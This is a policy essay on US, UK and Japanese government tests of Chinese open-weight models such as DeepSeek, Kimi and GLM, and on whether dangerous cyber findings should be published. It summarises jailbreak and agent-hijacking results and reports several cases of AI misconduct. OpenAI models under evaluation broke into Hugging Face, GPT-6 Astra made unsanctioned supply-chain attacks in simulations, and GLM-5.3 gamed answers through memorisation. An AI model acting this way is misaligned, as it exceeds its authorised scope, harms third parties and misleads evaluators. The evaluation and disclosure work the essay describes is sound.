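# Published government evaluations of a rival nation's open-weight AI models

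## Which governments test a rival's AI models and what they have published

Since September 2025, the United States government has tested AI models from Chinese companies and published the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a study of two Chinese models in July 2026 and another with CAISI that same month. Japan's AI Safety Institute published one in October 2026. The American and British testers name each model, score it against American ones and increasingly describe how much it helps someone attack a computer system.

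The Chinese developers give away the weights of these models, so a foreign government can test them freely. Their availability is also much of the reason governments want to test them.

### Open weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some code to run them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their strongest models private. Customers send requests to the companies' servers and receive answers. The companies can therefore log requests, filter answers, close accounts, patch weaknesses or take a model off the market.

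DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), the three Chinese developers in the reports, publish their models' weights. UK AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, explains why people want open weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a narrow task, and pay only for the computing. No provider can change or discontinue the copy it runs. Some safety research, including some of UK AISI's, also needs access to the weights.

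When a developer releases a model's weights, its monitoring, filters and bans work only on its own service. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, still applies to copies run elsewhere, but UK AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. Copies spread to private systems that nobody can monitor. If a model turns out to be dangerous after release, its developer cannot recall it, which is why UK AISI calls the risk of misuse from highly capable open-weight models persistent and irreversible.

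Open weights also let CAISI test a Chinese model by downloading it, without the kind of voluntary agreement under which it examines American companies' models. In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud processors with the developer's recommended settings, and checked that its copy worked properly by reproducing a score that DeepSeek had reported on a science exam. Testing is harder before the weights are released. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, and the two institutes could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was then hosted.

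### What the testers measure

The largest part of most reports covers capability, meaning how many tasks of a given kind the model completes. CAISI uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in cyber operations, software engineering, science and mathematics, and later added abstract reasoning. One of its cyber benchmarks has 285 hard puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately flawed program. In another benchmark, PortBench, the model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private so that developers cannot train models on it.

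By mid-2026 the cyber tests had moved closer to real attacks. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, starts from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each one, from reaching and triggering the flaw, to reading and writing memory at will, to controlling what the program does next, and finally to running code of the attacker's choice. UK AISI uses The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Nobody defends the network and there is no penalty for setting off alerts, so a completed run is evidence about small, poorly protected organisations rather than well-guarded ones.

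For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI wanted to measure each model's best performance, so they switched off the protective filters around the American closed models, because refusals would have lowered their scores. Paying customers get those models with the filters on. A closed model's capability score can therefore overstate what an ordinary attacker could get from it, while an open-weight model's score is much closer to what anyone can get.

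Evaluators also test safeguards, usually by sending the model plainly harmful requests, sometimes wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), and counting how many it answers. In the first report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. Later reports added narrower checks, such as whether a model will help develop a cyber exploit or answer sensitive biology questions. In its findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) acknowledged that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. A good jailbreak score for such a model therefore mostly describes what a casual user, or a customer of a company hosting the model, will encounter.

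Agent hijacking is a different danger because the victim is the user. An AI agent is a model that acts for a user, for example by reading email, browsing the web or running programs. An attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and the test measures how often the agent follows it instead of doing the user's task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model followed such instructions, on average, 12 times as often as the American frontier models in the test. This result matters most to companies deciding whether to build on DeepSeek.

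CAISI also tests political content by asking questions on which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has a position and measuring the share of the party's talking points that the answer agrees with. It ran this test in four languages on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The early reports also cover what a model costs to finish the same tasks as an American one and how often people have downloaded it from model-sharing sites.

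### CAISI, UK AISI and the order to publish

CAISI grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which was already part of NIST. NIST (2025) reported in June of that year that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, had announced plans to turn the institute into industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick had described the idea at an awards ceremony in late May. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that people want somewhere to go to learn whether a model is safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it," which leaves CAISI's power in what it measures and chooses to publish.

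The centre's duties go beyond safety. According to its own page, now under the name CAISSI, it leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical risks. It assesses American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and it looks for backdoors and foreign influence. It also works to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and to secure US dominance of international standards. The same office therefore compares American and Chinese models and promotes the American side, which affects how much weight outsiders give its comparisons.

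In July 2025 the White House issued America's AI Action Plan, a list of tasks for federal agencies. CAISI says the plan directs it to research frontier models from the People's Republic of China (PRC, the term US reports use) and to publish evaluations of them. CAISI published the first report on 30 September, and Lutnick credited the plan for it in the press release.

The unit has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described it as "recently renamed" in late October 2026. The new wording matches an order that agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence", covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The American reports on Chinese models up to September 2026 carry the old name.

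UK AISI, the British government's testing body, has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. It gives a different reason for looking at Chinese models. Its July 2026 study groups models as open or closed, not as American or Chinese, and treats the gap between the two groups as the months defenders have to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone without the safeguards. The study was its first public analysis of this gap, though it had run similar tests on open-weight models through 2025 and kept them internal.

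### The reports, September 2025 to October 2026

CAISI published a web summary of its GLM-5.2 evaluation on 17 July 2026, along with a 21-page document dated 8 July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It turned to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and ran its own tests of the model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives CAISI's estimate of how far GLM-5.3 trails American systems. The Japanese institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published a short note and a detailed report on GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found its attack-code capability to be more than double the previous model's,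 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Date | Model | Developer | Publisher | Domains tested | Finding in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | CAISI | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics; cost; jailbreaks; agent hijacking; political content; adoption | Behind American models on performance, cost, security and adoption |
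| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | CAISI | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics; political content; adoption | Most capable PRC model at its release, still behind the leading American ones |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | CAISI | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics; cost | About eight months behind the frontier |
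| 8 July 2026 (public 17 July) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | CAISI | General and cyber capability; cyber and biology safeguards; jailbreaks; agent hijacking | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; mixed safeguards |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai, DeepSeek | UK AISI | Cyber | Four to seven months behind closed models |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well below the strongest American models |
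| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | CAISI, as Fasano and colleagues reported | Cyber | Most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind American systems |
| 30 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Japan's AI Safety Institute, as 日本時事新聞 reported | Writing attack code | More than twice the ability of the previous model |

The reports narrowed in scope over the year. The first covered prices, downloads and party talking points as well as cyber ability, but by late July 2026 they covered only cyber ability. The testers also got faster. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking appeared five weeks after the model, the one on GLM-5.2 a month after, and the joint report on Kimi K3 within a week. The Kimi K3 report was quicker partly because the two institutes did less testing. The model's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, and the institutes labelled the whole assessment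 preliminary.

Other bodies have made public claims about a rival's models without running this kind of test. In September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned in an official journal of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of it (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. On 20 November the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation of PRC open-weight models. It concluded that American businesses already use the models widely, and that they can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Part of the investigation is in a classified annex.

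Such material is often withheld when it concerns what a tool can do for an attacker. UK AISI, for example, did not disclose the size of the gap it measured in 2025 until July 2026. But that same month, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI announced that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. People looking for a model to help them break into systems could read the announcement, and nobody could withdraw the model once its weights were released. It is unclear whether publishing this finding fits the practice of withholding dangerous ones.

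## The view that findings about dangerous capabilities should be withheld

People who favor withholding such findings argue that accurate information can do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." The definition excludes false information. If an evaluator wrongly announces that a model can design a pathogen, the announcement may frighten people or mislead a ministry, but it gives an attacker nothing that works. Concern about publishing results therefore grows with the quality of the test.

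### How a test result becomes a hazard

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard is specific material, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a well-prepared person can develop without being given the details. One of his examples is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard may contain nothing new, and the harm comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is the potent one.

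A single cyber test can produce all of these hazards. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a known flaw in a web browser and the model writes code that exploits it. The code is a data hazard, since anyone with a copy can run it against people who have not updated their browsers. The news that the model succeeded is an idea hazard. Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in repeating it, and with an AI model, that may only require giving the same model the same request. The model's name and score are an attention hazard, since a criminal group with little time and dozens of models to choose from can use them to decide which to try first.

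Publishing findings about a model's dangerous capabilities can add to the risk even if the model is already public. Bostrom thought that an idea in the public domain can do further harm, because each new discussion makes it more salient. He described an adversary as facing "a vast search task" among countless ways of doing damage. A ranked table of models narrows that search.

Evaluators also produce new hazardous information. Bostrom made this point about military research, where a country may develop a weapon, have the design leak, and end up fighting its own invention. He uses the term "enemy hazard" for the general danger that information makes an enemy stronger. Something similar can happen with elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance. NIST's draft guide for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommended adjusting prompts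 and software tools, or training the model further, to maximise its performance on tasks relevant to misuse. It also recommended giving the red team, the people who try to get past the safeguards, at least as much information as an attacker would have. A careful test of this kind is close to a rehearsal of the attack, and its working notes could save a real attacker considerable effort.

Publication also cannot be undone. An institute that withholds too much can release the rest later, though this causes some delay and suspicion. But once an institute has published a working jailbreak, it can only hope that developers fix the weakness before many people use it. A tester who is unsure whether a detail is dangerous therefore has a good reason to leave it out.

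Bostrom himself wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, because the benefits of information far outweigh its harms. He added that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz arguing that access to classified information is many insiders' main source of power. When an institute withholds a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the result would help an attacker or embarrass a friendly company.

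Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and pursue it harder. If a testing institute reported on every leading model except one, readers might suspect that it had found something dangerous. To reveal as little as possible by withholding findings, the institute needs a rule that treats harmless and alarming results alike.

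### Whether there is a written rule

UK AISI has explained several times why it withholds information, but it has not set out a rule. Three months after its launch, it wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it kept the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed." It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The risk of manipulation comes from developers, who could prepare a model for a test they had seen in advance, whereas the restriction on sensitive material is mostly meant to guard against attackers and hostile states.

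The same document included a select portion of UK AISI's findings. The institute reported that users broke through models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting techniques, and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. It also reported that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It did not name the models or print the jailbreak prompts. When the institute released test results on five models in May 2024, it called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu, in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), pointed out that readers could not know which models were tested or whether the testers had the latest versions.

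UK AISI took the same position in later statements. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it wrote that it could not release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material." Elsewhere it cites sensitivity as its reason for not publishing the full scope of its methods and research objectives.

In December 2025 UK AISI published much more about its results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of work with more than 30 leading systems. Compared with people who had only the internet, people without expertise who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. UK AISI explained that it scored such protocols out of ten for feasibility and checked some of them in a laboratory. It still withheld details of its high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse,"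 and said it meant to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers.

The American guidance is addressed to developers, but it comes from CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and deals with the same choice. In its 2025 draft, NIST suggested that developers describe each capability test in enough detail for others to reproduce it, but that they might share sensitive details only with national security authorities. For red-team exercises, it suggested recording a high-level summary of the results. It also asked developers to consider when they and the public will each learn of a way around the safeguards, and whether a quick fix is technically possible.

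In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor first, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private, as CAISI does with PortBench. The guide does not cover red-teaming, tests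 of AI agents or studies of how much a model helps a human do something. These tests and studies produce many of the findings that an attacker would want.

The fullest written statement is a post for the network's series on good practice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* ISED is Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development. Its default is to maximise transparency. Evaluators should report what they tested and why, the methods, the settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. They should then practise what the post calls selective disclosure, holding back three kinds of material:

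- datasets with dangerous contents, such as question-and-answer pairs on making weapons or conducting cyberattacks;
- insights from adversarial testing, because full publication of jailbreak work would hand the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook";
- test questions that developers could train on.

ISED wants evaluators to describe the material they withhold. For a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps supply invented examples, so that readers can judge the result. It also wants the amount of detail to depend on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the finding, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks can receive more under controls, and developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities, to improve their models.

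All of this is advice. NIST's draft allows for alternative practices, and ISED presents its guidance as what "we propose" and leaves evaluators to decide what to withhold. ISED sets no score above which a result becomes too dangerous to publish, does not say who should make the decision, and gives no deadline for releasing withheld findings. UK AISI's public statements are no more specific. Withholding is therefore a practice with some written principles behind it, and it has exceptions. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI publicly introduced an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems.

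### What is public about American closed models

The best-documented case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI named the model and published its scores. Some scores came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

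It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. Because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network there, UK AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

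UK AISI disclosed a good deal about how it ran the test. Each attempt on a simulated network had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected further gains with a larger budget. This gives attackers a mild hint about how to get more out of the model, which is to spend more money. A separate paper describes The Last Ones in more detail. The post contains no exploit code and no record of what the model typed. It ends by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep comprehensive logs.

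Around the start of May, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to finish one of its multi-step simulations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on, more often in simulations than its predecessors. UK AISI also publishes trend estimates. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even that pace.

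By 2026 the British institute was publishing alarming cyber scores for American models and identifying them by name, whereas in 2024 it had used colour names. Anyone who defends withholding as the established practice has to account for this change. The institute still protects the contents of its high-risk tasks, but it no longer hides which model did well on cyber tests.

CAISI has published much less about American models. In late 2024, its predecessor and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both institutes announced the work. Those tests are the only evaluations of named American models in a June 2026 copy of NIST's list of CAISI news, although the list may be incomplete. By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to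 AI models*. Most of that work seems to have stayed private.

Developers publish their own results in long documents called system cards when they release a model. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has separate sections on chemical and biological threats, the model's ability to work autonomously, and cyber capabilities. If a government tester withholds a finding about an American model, the public therefore usually has another source of information, though the tester may be the only source without a stake in the product.

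### Five levels of detail

"Published" and "withheld" are too coarse to describe any of these cases. UK AISI published part of its findings on Mythos Preview and withheld the rest. ISED distinguishes between audiences but does not grade the level of detail. The scale below is this reference's own, made to compare reports from different institutes, and runs from the least revealing information to the most.

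| Level | What readers learn | Example from American models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. That a test was run | An institute has examined a model, or some number of models | CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations |
| 2. Overall verdict | How capable or how safe the tester thinks the model is | UK AISI's description of GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks |
| 3. Scores by named benchmark | How the model did on each test, often beside its rivals | Mythos Preview's 73% on expert-level challenges |
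| 4. Tasks and elicitation methods | What the model had to do, and the prompts, tools and budget that got it there | Public in part for The Last Ones; UK AISI keeps back the details of high-risk tasks |
| 5. Harmful outputs | The exploit, the dangerous instructions or the laboratory protocol itself | None in UK AISI's post on Mythos Preview |

Publishing one level of detail can reveal another. A named score on a public benchmark, such as ExploitBench, gives away much of the level above because readers can look up the tasks, which they can't do with a private benchmark. A description of a method may also be nearly as useful as the method itself. In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information about them, because the answer affects how well restrictions on access to those tools can work.

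Evaluators can publish a model's capability level without naming the model. In 2024, UK AISI could publish results for "the red model" without telling an attacker which product to try. Naming a model creates most of the risk of drawing attackers' attention to it, but a hospital or ministry choosing a model needs the name, so anonymous results are less useful to them.

On this scale, ISED's advice on withholding covers tasks, methods and outputs. It does not ask evaluators to withhold verdicts or scores, and its default of transparency favours publishing both. UK AISI's 2024 wording is broader, since a score alone can be sensitive to national security. The case for withholding scores and verdicts too can draw on Bostrom's attention hazard and the institute's earlier practice, but the newer guidance gives it little support.

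### When withholding protects anyone

Bostrom left the policy implications of his analysis for another paper, so his definitions do not establish when a tester should withhold findings. The reasons evaluators give suggest three conditions for withholding them.

Withholding a result protects people only while attackers lack another way to get it. This is largely the case for American closed models. The Decoder notes that the companies give CAISI versions with reduced safety guardrails, and some of the models are not yet on sale, so an attacker with a normal account would struggle to reproduce CAISI's results. Withholding protects people much less when the model has open weights, because attackers can download it and run their own tests. This is the main argument for publishing.

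Some tests are also easier for outsiders to repeat than others. Running a public benchmark takes some skill and money for computing. Repeating UK AISI's biology work would take specialists to write the tasks and judge the answers, and a laboratory to check them. A tester could therefore have good grounds for publishing a model's cyber scores while withholding its biology results.

Delaying publication is most useful when someone who is told privately can use the time to act on the finding. A closed model's developer can fix the weakness or postpone the release. The British government claims in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that the institute's findings inform its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, and help companies decide how to deploy their models. In September 2025, UK AISI also described its continuing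 voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.

The private channel works much less well when the developer is in a rival country. ISED suggests sending jailbreak findings to the developer or to government bodies such as the network's members, and China is not a member. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examined the risks of such exchanges in four areas of safety research and singled out tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as work involving national security information that could leak to the other side. To convince a Chinese developer that its model gives dangerous answers about nerve agents, an American tester might have to show the questions and explain why the answers are good, which would reveal some of what American weapons experts know. A bare warning would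 reveal less, but the developer would have little reason to believe it and little information to act on.

A defender of secrecy can reply that withholding a finding has some value even when nobody can fix the problem, because attackers must then discover it themselves. That is true of findings that are hard to repeat. When others will soon make the same finding, secrecy delays attackers only briefly, and the people at risk cannot use that time to prepare because they have not heard about the danger.

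**The detail helps attackers more than defenders.** How much more depends on what is published. If a hospital's IT department learns that a model can take over a poorly defended network, it can install updates sooner and check who has access to what. It would gain almost nothing from the model's commands, while an attacker could copy them. The imbalance is even clearer for laboratory protocols, because hardly anyone needs a working recipe to defend the public. The balance is closer for tasks and methods. Outside researchers need to know the budget, the tools and the kind of task to judge whether a score means what the tester claims, and a company that makes intrusion-detection software might learn more from the model's commands than from any score. ISED's answer is controlled access, in which the institute vets such readers and gives them the material privately.

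## The view that governments should publish what they find

Most of the conditions that make withholding findings useful are missing for Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights and run tests, a British or American institute has no authority over the developer, and nobody can take back a model that people have already copied.

People who favour publishing start from these facts and add claims about who benefits. CAISI mostly cites its instruction in the AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of PRC models. UK AISI has explained its reasons more fully, and security companies, researchers and newsletter writers have given other reasons.

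### Nobody can recall the model

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can change its own service and its next model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Warning the developer privately therefore leaves most of the danger in place. Attackers can study their copies for as long as they like, while a hospital that relies on public information learns nothing about the problem.

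Outsiders do run their own tests. Irregular, which evaluates the security risks of AI models, tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The computing is also cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker would still need the simulated network, or a real one to practise on.

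In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes a related argument that restricting access to the models without a supervised alternative pushes users towards suppliers nobody monitors, so governments see less without reducing the risk in proportion. This doesn't apply neatly to test results, because withholding a score doesn't drive anyone to an unmonitored supplier.

The argument from irreversible release shows at most that secrecy achieves little. It assumes that attackers would have found the model anyway, which is likely for a skilled group but less likely for a novice who picks tools from headlines. Irreversibility also makes a mistake in publishing worse, because nobody can withdraw the model if a report steers a criminal towards it. Advocates of publishing still have to explain who the findings would make safer.

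### Time for defenders

UK AISI says that publishing helps the people who defend computer systems. It calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", because security teams with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an open-weight model reaches the same level. Defenders who know the length of the lag know roughly how long they have to do this.

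UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. With that lag, they would match the skills of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between August and November. UK AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that its measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made. But the forecast fits a September report by an American developer that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, as the House Homeland Security Committee noted.

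In issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark drew a wider conclusion from UK AISI's study. He described a "controllable frontier" and a "lawless openly diffused frontier" moving closer together. Most AI policy, he wrote, relies on intervening through a small number of companies, for example by filtering answers or checking customers' identities. That stops working once the weights of strong models are public. If he is right, legislators have as much need as security teams to know how far open models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in people worrying about open ones.

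The argument assumes that defenders can use the closed models during the window. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards interfered because the analysis involved sending real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Uren (2026) uses the case in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* to argue against banning foreign open-weight models. The case also complicates the idea that the window closes when an open model catches up, because the open model was the one that helped Hugging Face. A published cyber score can help defenders, as well as attackers, find a useful model.

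For publication to help, defenders also have to act differently because of the number. UK AISI's repeated advice, to invest in basic security and use AI for defence, would be sound whether the lag were three months or twelve. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that such figures influence governments much either. She notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for a year, while people in Washington still talk as if China were catching up or winning. "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," she writes. But she is discussing whether America can risk slowing AI development, and a bank's security manager may be easier to persuade than Congress.

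UK AISI's conduct fits poorly with its argument, because it did not publish the 2025 lag of six to ten months while defenders still had that much time to prepare.

### Companies that have to choose a model

A company deciding whether to build on a Chinese model needs to know how well it works and how safely it behaves, but the developer's announcement may leave out much of this. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared its results for each subject with those Z.ai had published. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyber ability, agent security or safeguards. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests.

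Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with its private PortBench test, where GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 60.7%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was well below even the older Opus 4.6 on this test. The gap to Opus 4.8 was smaller, at 75.3% against 87.1%, on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding benchmark whose problems may have appeared in models' training data. A buyer who had seen only the public benchmark would have thought the two models closer than they were.

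The check also produced a good result for Z.ai, as all 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 failed. A company planning to let the model read its email would want to know that.

Chinese open-weight models have many users. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Some users may not know which model they are using. The House committee warned that people can rename an open-weight model, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A published evaluation helps only users who can trace their software back to the model that was tested.

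Private firms can do some of this checking instead of governments. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, describes a test in which Vals AI, an evaluation company, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Contrary to a common belief, the Chinese models did not always defend Beijing. Asked whether China violates human rights, for instance, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes. Ozerov argues that this information can help users, companies and governments choose models, and CAISI makes the same case for its own political tests.

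Governments have an advantage in tests that require weapons expertise or access to American models with their filters switched off. Biology is the clearest example, but testers also have the most reason to withhold details about it, so the public sees few details of the independent checks that are most valuable.

### Whether outsiders can check the testers

CAISI's duties include promoting American AI, so it should publish its methods to let readers check its results and dispute its choices. The appendices to the GLM-5.2 report list the benchmarks, computing budgets and settings. CAISI also explains there that it ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai and disclosed that scores fell by 5–10% without it.

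Published figures also let readers notice disagreements. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In their Kimi K3 assessment later in July, UK AISI and CAISI scored the same model at 24% on it, without explaining the difference. The difference is too small to change the verdict, but it suggests that a gap of two or three points between models on this test means little.

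Outside testers have also qualified one of CAISI's main findings, that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reported that the two models showed comparable technical depth on short, bounded tasks. On long attacks made of many dependent steps, GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's challenges, and Opus 4.6 did better. Outside testers could not have made this correction if CAISI's finding had been classified, and they cannot check the classified annex to the House committee's investigation.

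Much of CAISI's evidence is closed to outsiders as well. PortBench, the test that undercut Z.ai's coding claim, is private, as are the hijacking and safeguard benchmarks, so nobody outside can rerun them. There is a good reason to keep tests private, since a public test may soon measure what models have memorised. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, Help Net Security reported. As a compromise, CAISI describes its private tests without publishing them. It says, for example, that its cyber safeguards test has 30 malicious requests and tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model. Readers can judge from this whether the test is too small, but not whether the questions were any good.

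### How much detail, and about whose models

These arguments justify different amounts of publication, and only one of them depends on the model being open-weight.

| Argument for publishing | Detail it supports | American closed models too? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | Verdicts and scores, plus methods where the benchmark is already public | No, only American open-weight models |
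| Defenders need time to prepare | A verdict on the lag, plus scores for each kind of attack | Yes |
| Buyers need an independent check | Scores for a named model, including its safeguards | Yes |
| Outsiders should be able to check the testers | Tasks and methods | Yes |

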